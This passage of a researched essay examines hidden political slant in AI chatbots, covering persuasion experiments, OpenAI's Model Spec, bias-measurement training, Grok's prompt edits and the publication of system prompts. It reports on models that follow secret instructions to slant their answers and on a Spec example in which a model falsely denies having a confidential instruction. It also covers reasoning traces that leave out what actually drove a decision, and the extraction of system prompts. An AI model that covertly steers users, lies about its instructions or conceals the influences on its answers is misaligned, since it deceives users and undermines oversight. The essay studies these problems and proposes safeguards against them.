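Törnberg and Schimmel propose another reason, that models respond to an ordinary test as if a left-leaning person were asking. Before the models answered each of the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers had them name the option the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive Democrat and 19 per cent for a conservative Republican. When asked in separate prompts who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic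 in 94 per cent of responses, often because of the multiple-choice format.

These reports are some evidence of what happens inside the models, but they can't establish it. A model might name the option it would choose anyway and attribute it to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel treat the reports as behaviour, not as a reliable account of the model's computation. The experiment with stated identities is stronger evidence because only the opening sentence changed.

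The measured left lean is real despite this finding, since people often ask questions without stating their politics, and all six models leaned left when asked that way. But a single score describes a model's answers to only one kind of asker. GPT-5's reported score is −1.07, but it can score +0.47 on the same questions. A better audit would give scores for several realistic askers, including one who doesn't state their politics. For comparisons over time, keeping the wording fixed removes much of the problem, although a new version of a model may infer a different asker from the same words.

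This also complicates Parikh's conclusion that GPT had "mostly decided already". His voters revealed nothing about themselves, so GPT may have answered as if they leaned left. During Japan's Lower House election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented voters. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, the voters' policy positions shifted the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details shifted them by at most 7. Rerunning Convovo's 30 races with search off and a conservative voter's positions in the question would show how much of GPT's preference for Democrats remains.

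## Do slanted answers change what people think?

Researchers test whether slanted chatbot answers change people's opinions by randomly assigning participants to a slanted or a neutral chatbot and comparing their opinions afterwards. In most of these experiments, opinions move towards the slant by the end of the session. There is much less evidence on whether the shift lasts for months.

### A chatbot with a secret slant

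The experiment closest to hidden steering used a small sample and an old model. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans online, half Democrats and half Republicans, and told them only that they would be using AI language models. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slanted versions by adding instructions to each message that participants couldn't see. These gave the model a political leaning and specified how it should treat the study's topics.

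In the first task, participants used a chatbot to learn about two little-known topics. Conservatives usually support one of them (covenant marriage, for example, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage) and liberals the other. Four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine. All participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after using the chatbot.

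On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative version moved towards the conservative position. Their odds of moving any given distance that way were 2.7 times as high as with the neutral version (the coefficient is 0.98, and $e^{0.98} \approx 2.7$). On the liberal topics, the conservative version multiplied the odds of such a move by about four for members of both parties. The liberal version had no extra effect on those topics because the neutral version, which nobody had steered, had already moved people to the left.

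In the second task, participants acted as mayor of a city and divided money among four services. They showed the chatbot their first draft, discussed it, and submitted a final budget. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their own party.

| Service | Democrats, conservative version | Republicans, liberal version |
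|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

When the chatbot leaned against the participant's views, four of the eight changes differed from the neutral group's at the 5 per cent significance level, compared with all eight when it leaned the same way. Slanted answers can therefore move people who disagree with the slant, but they more reliably moved people in a direction they already favoured.

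The slanted versions used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in what they emphasised. The conservative version talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version talked about a more equitable society. The empty-homes example has the same kind of tilt.

When asked afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had used a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased, though some may have been guessing. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between these people and those who missed the slant, but the sample may have been too small to detect one.

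The evidence that knowing about AI helps people resist slanted answers is weak. On the conservative topics, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved further left than other Democrats. There were only 49 of them, and they may have differed in other ways. Fisher and colleagues also included this knowledge as a control variable, but that by itself can only show whether more knowledgeable people shifted differently on average, not whether the slant affected them less.

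Two later experiments better isolated the effect of emphasis. One of them, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values made different choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike and 1968 student protests. They then asked about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

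| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Shu and colleagues compared each summary with Wikipedia, but a hidden instruction replaces the chatbot's usual answer, which in many tests already leans left. Compared with GPT-4o's usual summary, the liberal framing moved readers by 0.10 points on a five-point scale and the conservative framing moved them by 0.21 in the other direction, both small shifts. The liberal framing moved all groups, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative.

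### Slanted writing suggestions

Slanted text also affects people who use AI to help them write rather than to answer questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI writing assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

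Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while a tool suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than those of people who wrote without help. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. They shifted less in another group, who read the tool's arguments as a list before writing, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect.

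In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Neither warning some participants beforehand that the tool was biased nor telling others right afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

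Together with Fisher and colleagues' result on noticing bias, this suggests that a general warning about bias would do little to protect users. The size of the effect applies less well to people who only read a chatbot's answers, because writing a case for a position can itself change a person's opinion.

### Open persuasion

Much larger experiments measure how well chatbots persuade people when researchers tell them to. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led one that appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It involved nearly 77,000 British voters and more than 700 political topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. The chatbots that gave the most facts persuaded best, Smithsonian Magazine reported, but they also made the most inaccurate claims. The researchers warned that powerful actors with privileged access to post-training could gain "a substantial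 advantage" in shaping public opinion, according to a London School of Economics summary.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Conversations with the chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. The videos lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time and argument. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least.

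*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters in conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters by 8.3. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

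This study also has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 participants answered the same questions again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

None of these figures estimates the effect of a hidden instruction. The models were told to persuade people and argued one side throughout, making an average of 37 checkable claims per conversation in the AI Security Institute and Oxford study. The slanted answer about empty homes contains only a few such claims, and its reader may not ask a follow-up question. Participants had also agreed to a paid conversation on a subject that researchers chose, whereas chatbot users choose their own questions and may never ask about the subject on which a developer wants to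 influence opinion.

The baseline also differs, because researchers compared persuasion with an unrelated video, a blank page or a non-political chat, while steering should be compared with the answer the chatbot would have given without the instruction. These differences probably make the effects of open persuasion larger than those of a slanted answer. Secrecy could make a slanted answer more persuasive, since people may resist an argument they recognise as one. The second experiment on writing suggestions gives this idea little support, because warning people about the slant beforehand did not reduce the shift.

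### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect of slanted answers on a population depends on how many people ask, what they ask about, how often they return and how long the effect on each person lasts. It also depends on what else they read. If a chatbot's slanted answer replaces an equally slanted advertisement, there may be no net change.

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In the same survey, conducted in February, 44 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude (The Next Web, 2026). About four in ten use chatbots to search for information, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Political use is rarer. In a May 2026 Change Research poll of registered voters, 15 per cent planned to get political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking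 AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$\Delta = a \times s \times q \times d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average shift across all voters, $a$ is the share who ask chatbots about politics, and $s$ is the share of those people who use the altered chatbot. Of these users, $q$ is the share who ask about the affected subject while the instruction is live, and $d$ is the average effect on them.

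The poll gives 0.15 for $a$. Pew's figures imply that $s$ is 8/49, or about 0.16, for a product as widely used as Grok and 44/49, or about 0.90, for one as widely used as ChatGPT. No survey gives $q$, so this example assumes it is 0.5. The two values for $d$, 12.9 and 1.9 points, come from the AI Security Institute and Oxford study.

| Per million voters | Product like Grok | Product like ChatGPT |
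|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot about politics | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Use the altered product | 24,000 | 135,000 |
| Ask about the affected subject | 12,000 | 67,500 |
| Average shift straight afterwards, all voters | 0.15 points | 0.87 points |
| Average shift months later, all voters | 0.02 points | 0.13 points |

A shift of 0.13 points on a 100-point scale is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect, but it could matter in a very close election. If each point of attitude meant that one more person in a hundred changed their vote, about 1,300 of the 67,500 would switch sides, changing the margin by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. That assumption is generous, because people can change their view of a policy without changing their vote. Candidate preferences may also be harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an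 experiment in which a chatbot trained to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that everyone who has ever used a product asks it about politics, and that a slanted answer is as persuasive as a 14-minute argument. For a narrow edit that lasts a day, $q$ would be close to zero. But the calculation counts only one conversation per person and leaves out people who read AI summaries in search results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicts that those summaries will reach many more voters than chatbots do.

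### The sceptical case

Hackenburg and colleagues themselves give some of the best reasons to doubt their results. Digital messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. People have limited attention and settled opinions, and few would spend 14 minutes on an argument about policy outside a paid survey. The participants had also volunteered for such conversations, and people who wouldn't may respond differently.

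Participants may also report the opinion they think a researcher wants. That could inflate the immediate effects, especially when people answer the same question just before and just after a conversation. It does not explain well why some of the shift remained after five months or more, though only about a seventh of it was left by then.

A chatbot may also be better at weakening people's political views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports this result from an experiment with GPT-4 on 1,968 people. Some of the evidence on slant fits this. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, the conservative version did not significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, perhaps because their support was already high. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, however, conservative summaries moved conservative readers further right.

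The main reply to the sceptics is that people use chatbots repeatedly. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News's arrival in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, which suggests that regular exposure to a slanted source can affect elections. A second argument is that rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, while one slanted chatbot pushes all its users the same way. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of writing suggestions, raises this concern about widely used models in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both arguments are plausible, but none of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use of a slanted chatbot.

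None of these studies measured opinion change from a prompt edit that a company had made. Shu and colleagues mention Grok's 2025 edit as an example, but tested summaries they had GPT-4o write. Chen and colleagues used Grok 4, and Hackenburg and colleagues used Grok 4.20, with the researchers' own instructions to persuade.

Researchers could test directly whether slanted answers change opinions, because xAI published its July 2025 prompts. They could randomly assign people to use the same model with either the 8 July or the 11 July prompt, let them ask their own questions, and survey them that day and again months later. The New York Times has already shown that the two prompts produce different answers. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of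 detecting a one-point difference.

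## Will a model carry out an instruction to slant its answers in secret?

In experiments, models have mostly carried out such instructions. GPT-3.5 took on the political leanings that Fisher and colleagues hid in each message. When Kröger and Barkett told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to sympathise secretly with a conspiracy theory, the models gave measurably different answers. Both teams were in the position of a company that builds on someone else's model. A developer that edits the prompt of its own app has more power, because it also trained the model.

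In that training, developers teach a model to follow the instructions of whoever deploys it, since a business can't use a chatbot that ignores its instructions. They also teach it to be honest with the person asking. These aims conflict when the instructions are to slant answers secretly, so what the model does depends largely on which aim the developer ranked higher.

### Where OpenAI's rules bind the model

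OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version sorts rules and instructions into five levels (OpenAI, 2025). No message can override the root rules at the top. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules and messages, then instructions from companies that build on the API, then the user's requests, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level.

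| Rule | Level | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups, no praise for violent extremism | Root | Nobody |
| Do not lie | User | OpenAI, the company using the API, or the user, by explicit instruction |
| Stay objective | User | The same |
| Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial | Guideline | The same, even by implication |

An instruction to praise Hitler would therefore fail, but honesty and balance are only defaults. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI approves of it answering "No" and giving an argument. OpenAI marks a reply that the model has no opinion as a violation. It acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI may act against the company's account, because its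 usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but it expects the model to follow the company's instruction.

OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any shift in factual stance "transparent and legible". That is true when the user gives the instruction, but when a company gives it in a hidden prompt, only the company can see the shift. OpenAI also trusts that companies that restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, but users won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed.

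The rules for ChatGPT are stricter. OpenAI promises never to use system messages there to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to be open about significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local laws. The promise about objectivity doesn't cover training. The Spec also lets legal compliance override principles that OpenAI otherwise protects in ChatGPT, so a state could still require a slant. If an employee broke the promise with an explicit instruction in a system message, the model should still obey under the ranking of instructions, unless a root rule prevented it or the model took the instruction for a mistake.

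Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, notes a similar weakness in an earlier version, in which whoever held the top level could change the other rules. He also lists a rule against targeted manipulation of political views, though a general tilt in everyone's answers may not count as targeted. OpenAI moved the root rules above system messages in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This protects the root rules from an edited prompt, but not the defaults below them. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to political balance or to the ranking.

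When users probe for confidential text, the Spec ranks a good answer best, followed by a refusal, an omission, a false statement and, last, revealing the text. In one example, a system message bans the word "delve" and marks the ban as strictly confidential. After some probing, the user demands a yes or no on whether the model has recently seen a phrase from the ban, and the approved answer is a false "NO". OpenAI expects such exchanges to be extremely rare, and the model may not lie to protect instructions that nobody has marked as confidential. But if a company marks a political instruction as confidential, a false denial can be the correct behaviour under the Spec. A chatbot's statement that it has no political instructions is therefore weak evidence, even when the model is working as its developer intended.

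### Measuring spin with paired requests

A model can slant its answers without being told to, which makes it harder to recognise when it is following a secret instruction. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to measure this slant and train it away. They define covert political bias as unequal treatment of matching subjects from opposite political sides, such as adding extra caveats for one side or holding the other to a higher standard of proof. Each answer may be defensible on its own, so the bias appears only when the answers are compared. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long critique. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular laws and movements.

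The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, gun control and Second Amendment rights, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. The model must describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, or argue that it is. Each request is worded in five ways, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 4 × 5).

GPT-5.5 then judges the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it checks both answers in a pair for unequal framing, using a list of 38 techniques, such as writing that one side "notes" and the other "claims". For "helpfulness consistency", it scores how fully each answer fulfills the request. The second name is misleading because this score is an average and does not compare the two sides. A model that refused every request would score zero even though it treated both sides identically.

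Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of these rewarded only helpfulness. For each topic in the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer in advance. It then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3. The reward for these prompts multiplies two scores:

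$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced but useless answer gets 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness. Adding the scores would give it half the maximum, but multiplying them gives it 0, so the model gets no reward for being evasive.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
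| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The small model overtook every large one on both measures. Prompting was less effective. With the even-handedness prompt that Anthropic publishes, Claude's sentiment score rose to 50.8 per cent but its helpfulness score fell to 52.4.

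The training also changed behaviour it did not directly target. On a set of paired political requests from Anthropic, Qwen's score for treating both sides alike rose from 82 to 98 per cent, and its refusals fell from 4 per cent to none. Its choices between American policy proposals moved towards the centre by about a sixth of the distance between simulated versions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though the researchers warn that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. In another test, the model chose between outcomes for different numbers of people, and the researchers inferred from its choices how it valued their lives. The value it placed on people of other political orientations typically differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. The main experiments measured helpfulness only on political requests,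 so they can't show whether other skills suffered.

A perfect score would not be desirable, because some of the pairs don't match. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a fair writer would not argue equally warmly that each is good. Gemini's two sample answers also set the midpoint, so if its left-leaning samples were milder than its right-leaning ones, the trained model would learn to treat slanted answers as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also note that their subjects are American or Western and that each test lasts a single exchange.

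To get the sample answers, the researchers prompted a leading 2026 model to appear neutral while pushing the reader to one side, and it complied. They also report that models without this instruction often gave answers to political questions that were indistinguishable from those of a model that had it. The main experiments do not test whether the retrained Qwen would resist a slanted system prompt. It might be more willing to follow one, because its training penalised hedging and refusal. A developer could also use the same training method to create a slant, by giving the highest reward to answers rated 4 instead of 3.

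### What a reasoning trace can leave out

A model's reasoning trace may not reveal a secret instruction, since models can leave out factors that affect their decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and checked whether the trace mentioned that detail when the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

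Most of these effects were small, and nobody had told the models to hide anything. But if a model can leave an influence out of its trace without being told to, a model told to conceal a political role could presumably leave that out too. The trace may then contain sensible reasons for an answer that the role determined. OpenAI shows readers at most a summary of the trace, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the raw text may contain content that breaks its rules. Readers can learn more by swapping the parties or names in a question than by reading a trace with nothing suspicious in it.

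### Reasons to refuse, and the replies

The main reason for developers to train models to refuse instructions to slant their answers in secret is that users can't consent to what they can't see. Someone who opens a campaign group's chatbot knows roughly what to expect and can allow for it, but a user of a general chatbot with a secret slant has no warning.

Scale is another reason for a model to refuse. A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage has to get it past reporters and editors, any of whom may object, resign or talk to a rival paper. A chatbot's owner can slant millions of conversations with a one-sentence instruction, without going through anyone who might object. A model that refused would restore a little of that resistance.

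A model's refusal would also limit what a single employee could do. According to xAI, the people who edited Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 acted without approval. If Grok had refused to follow their instructions, they would have needed access to its training as well.

The developer also controls the training and can remove a model's refusal to slant its answers. This may take little data, since 30 censored answers were enough to teach a small Qwen model to censor questions about Taiwan. But retraining and releasing a large model takes longer than editing a prompt and normally involves more people. The refusal would therefore still hinder a lone employee, though it would do little against a company whose leaders want the slant.

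Models also misjudge ordinary instructions. If 100 of a million system prompts ask for a secret political slant, a model that refuses 95 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest will refuse 95 bad prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, which might include prompts for a debating coach or a party's own help desk. This is a strong objection to having models refuse such prompts across the whole API, but a much weaker one for the developer's own app, which runs on a few prompts that the company can test before release.

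Another objection is that a model that refuses substitutes its own politics for the developer's. If models already treat left and right unequally, as the paired requests suggest, they may detect an instruction that goes against their lean sooner than one that agrees with it. OpenAI makes the related argument that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society.

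A narrower rule would partly address this. The model could refuse only instructions that depend on the user not knowing about them, whichever side they help. That would catch an order to deny the 2020 election result while posing as neutral. But it could miss instructions like the sentence about public bodies and universities in the empty-homes example, which is the kind a careful employee would write.

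During the episodes of February and May 2025, Grok sometimes disclosed its instructions or contradicted them, but this does not establish that models resist such instructions. These are anecdotes, selected because they were striking, and nobody counted the conversations in which Grok complied. A model that follows an instruction unevenly, or repeats text from its input, can also behave this way without resisting.

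### Declining openly

A model could also answer the question normally and add that it has not followed an instruction about how to treat the subject. This is better than silently ignoring the instruction, because the company's managers and the public would learn that someone had tried to slant the answer. It is also better than refusing, because the user still gets the information. The Spec already has a similar rule for instructions a model cannot carry out. The model should normally say openly that it can't follow them, then follow the rest.

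An open notice doesn't have to reveal the instruction's wording, so a company could keep its legitimate secrets. But the notice does reveal that a political instruction exists, and under the Spec a model should make a false statement rather than reveal confidential text. OpenAI would have to make an exception for political instructions, and put it at root level if it didn't want an edited system message to override it.

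Models sometimes invent instructions, and a chatbot that wrongly told thousands of people about a secret political order would needlessly damage trust in its developer. It would therefore be best to start with notices of explicit orders to mislead users about politics in a developer's own app, where there are few prompts and testing is practical. Even there, users could not check a notice unless the company published the prompt.

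## What would publishing system prompts have prevented?

If a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can read a political instruction as soon as it takes effect, provided the published text is complete and current. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, argues that a company with a public prompt can't slip in such a line "without everyone knowing". As of late 2026, no major developer is known to publish a prompt that is both complete and current.

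### What each developer publishes

Anthropic has the longest record of publishing system prompts. According to ITPro, its head of developer relations, Alex Albert, announced the policy on 26 August 2024, almost nine months before xAI published its own prompts. Neowin (2025) was therefore wrong to call xAI the first frontier company to do so. Anthropic publishes new versions quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and a day later Willison (2026) compared its prompt with the previous one in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Each model has its own page, with dated entries if Anthropic changes the prompt between releases.

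Willison has turned these pages into a history that a program updates daily. He has an OpenAI model summarise each change, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. The summaries include deletions, such as when Fable 5.1's prompt no longer had the rules against inviting users to keep talking. A new line about an election would also appear in the summaries, provided Anthropic put it in the published text.

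Anthropic's published system prompts omit much of the text Claude receives. Anthropic leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of its other products. In 2025 it also left out the instructions for Claude's tools, and *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes how they leaked. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, it gave rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to blocks of text that Anthropic adds for each feature. Claude's description of its own input is weak evidence, though the 2025 leak makes it believable.

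In October 2026 Anthropic's page on its prompts did not yet mention the unpublished versions that Claude uses for web searches, so a reader could easily have mistaken the published text for the whole prompt. Questions about candidates and current events often need a web search, so the unpublished versions probably matter more for politics than the published one.

xAI has published prompts for more of its products, but less reliably. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed files for Grok on its own site and on X, for the bot that replies to posts, for a feature that explains posts, and for text that xAI places ahead of API requests. The history has holes. As a commenter observed under isaacfrond's *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, a forum post, the project opened with a single version, so it never contained the edit of 14 May 2025. In late October 2025 xAI's GitHub page still dated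 the latest update to 2 September, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, since then.

There was thus one gap of at least seven weeks. SourcePulse also recorded six months without an update up to May 2026. Grok's live prompt may have stayed the same for part of that time. But in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

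xAI also promised in May 2025 to stop employees from bypassing review and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers. Outsiders can't inspect either measure, and the events of July count against both. According to Engadget, xAI traced the antisemitic posts to a change in upstream code, meaning code that runs before the reply bot. Either nobody reviewed the change or the reviewer missed what it would do. xAI also said that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. By its own timing the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. in California, at least three hours later.

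The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google, Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec with a list of changes, which let Zvi Mowshowitz review the autumn 2026 revision against the old text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. But the Spec does not contain the instructions ChatGPT receives on a given day.

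Anyone who wants to read unpublished system prompts has to extract them. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek report on a Washington Post article, describes how Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, got the most popular chatbots to reveal prompts of 2,300 to 27,000 words.

Companies that build on someone else's model tend to disclose even less. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* reports dozens of conversations with branded chatbots, virtually all of which refused to name the model they ran on. Even if OpenAI published ChatGPT's full prompt, users of a travel site's chatbot would not know what instructions the site had added.

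### The cases, one by one

The table shows what would likely have happened in each case if xAI and the Chinese companies had automatically published the complete text their models received as soon as the servers loaded it.

| Case | Would it have stopped the edit? | Shortened its life? | Shown the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, sources critical of Musk and Trump | Perhaps, by deterring the employee | Probably, by up to a few days | Yes, with the date of the edit |
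| May 2025, "white genocide" | Unlikely | By a few hours at most | Yes, with the exact wording |
| July 2025, lines on media bias and political incorrectness | No, they were public | No | Yes, once reporters ran tests |
| July 2025, old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts | Unlikely | Perhaps by several hours | Probably, because others could have tested xAI's explanation |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | No, there was no known edit | No | Only by ruling out an explicit instruction |
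| Unexplained tokens in Grok's API, 2026 | Unknown, there may be nothing to stop | Unknown | It would reveal the text, but not its effect |
| Chinese models | No | No | Partly, by separating the prompt from other causes |

Publishing Grok's system prompt might not have deterred the employee who edited it in February. xAI says this person believed the edit would help, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a line may not mind publishing it. Still, a sentence protecting the company's owner is harder to add when strangers will read it that day. A public prompt would also have helped after xAI removed the line. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation stayed cautious, and readers could have checked whether another instruction was responsible.

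Whoever edited the prompt in May bypassed a review, and could presumably have bypassed a rule requiring publication too. Publication works better if the server releases the text automatically, because then nobody has to remember or agree to do it. The server should also release everything else the model receives. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the instruction about South Africa reached Grok through an attached tool instead of the prompt. xAI's statement contradicts this, but a complete copy of what Grok received would have settled the question and shown the instruction's wording, which is still missing.

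The lines that xAI added on 6 July 2025 are the clearest evidence against relying on publication alone. Anyone could read them, and journalists reported on them, but they still led Grok to blame the left for political violence in the New York Times's test. Readers could object to the wording but couldn't tell from it how much Grok's answers would change.

The published prompt lines also misled people about the cause of the antisemitic posts. Willison first blamed those lines, which was reasonable because he could not see the instructions that xAI later named. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, he urged the company to update the public file automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates might still have missed the old instructions if they copied only the usual prompt file, because those instructions came from code elsewhere.

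Publishing Grok's system prompt did more to show how xAI responded to Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions than to explain them, since apparently no instruction had caused them. When xAI told Grok to stop relying on its owner's beliefs, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits, including one that told Grok not to trust web pages or posts about its own identity. Later versions are harder to follow. One Grok prompt with a reworded rule against relying on Musk's opinions is public because Johnson extracted it.

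Convovo found roughly 1,240 extra tokens in its requests to Grok. The files xAI published in 2025 included the text it placed ahead of API requests, so a researcher could count the tokens in that text and compare the totals. A close match would suggest that xAI still uses something similar, but a mismatch would prove little, because the company has had a year to revise the text.

A Chinese model's published prompt could look innocent even if its answers are politically steered. DeepSeek could publish R1's full prompt, and it might not mention Taiwan, because the model's stock statements are in its weights. Publication would be more informative for Alibaba's QwQ, which was stricter on the company's website than on researchers' own computers. If the website's prompt contained nothing political, a filter would become the most likely cause of the difference.

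Publishing a system prompt helps most when a careful reader can predict the problem from its wording. AI Futures Project attributes the inaccurate historical pictures Gemini produced in 2024 to an instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities in every picture that included people. The instruction ended by telling the model not to reveal these guidelines. Google has not confirmed that wording. If it is accurate, a reader could have tested the instruction the day Google added it by asking for pictures of German soldiers from the 1940s.

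### Approval by two people

An approval rule applies before an edit reaches anyone. One employee writes the change, a second reads and signs it, and the server rejects any text without both signatures. The server check matters most. In May 2025 xAI had a review that an insider could avoid, which suggests that the company relied on people to follow the procedure and had not made it technically impossible to skip.

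The rule must also cover every piece of code that can add text to the model's input. Otherwise it would not have stopped the old instructions that returned in July through an ordinary software update. It also has to work at night, because companies sometimes need to change a prompt quickly, as OpenAI did to limit GPT-4o's flattery. Having a second approver on call would delay a change by a few minutes.

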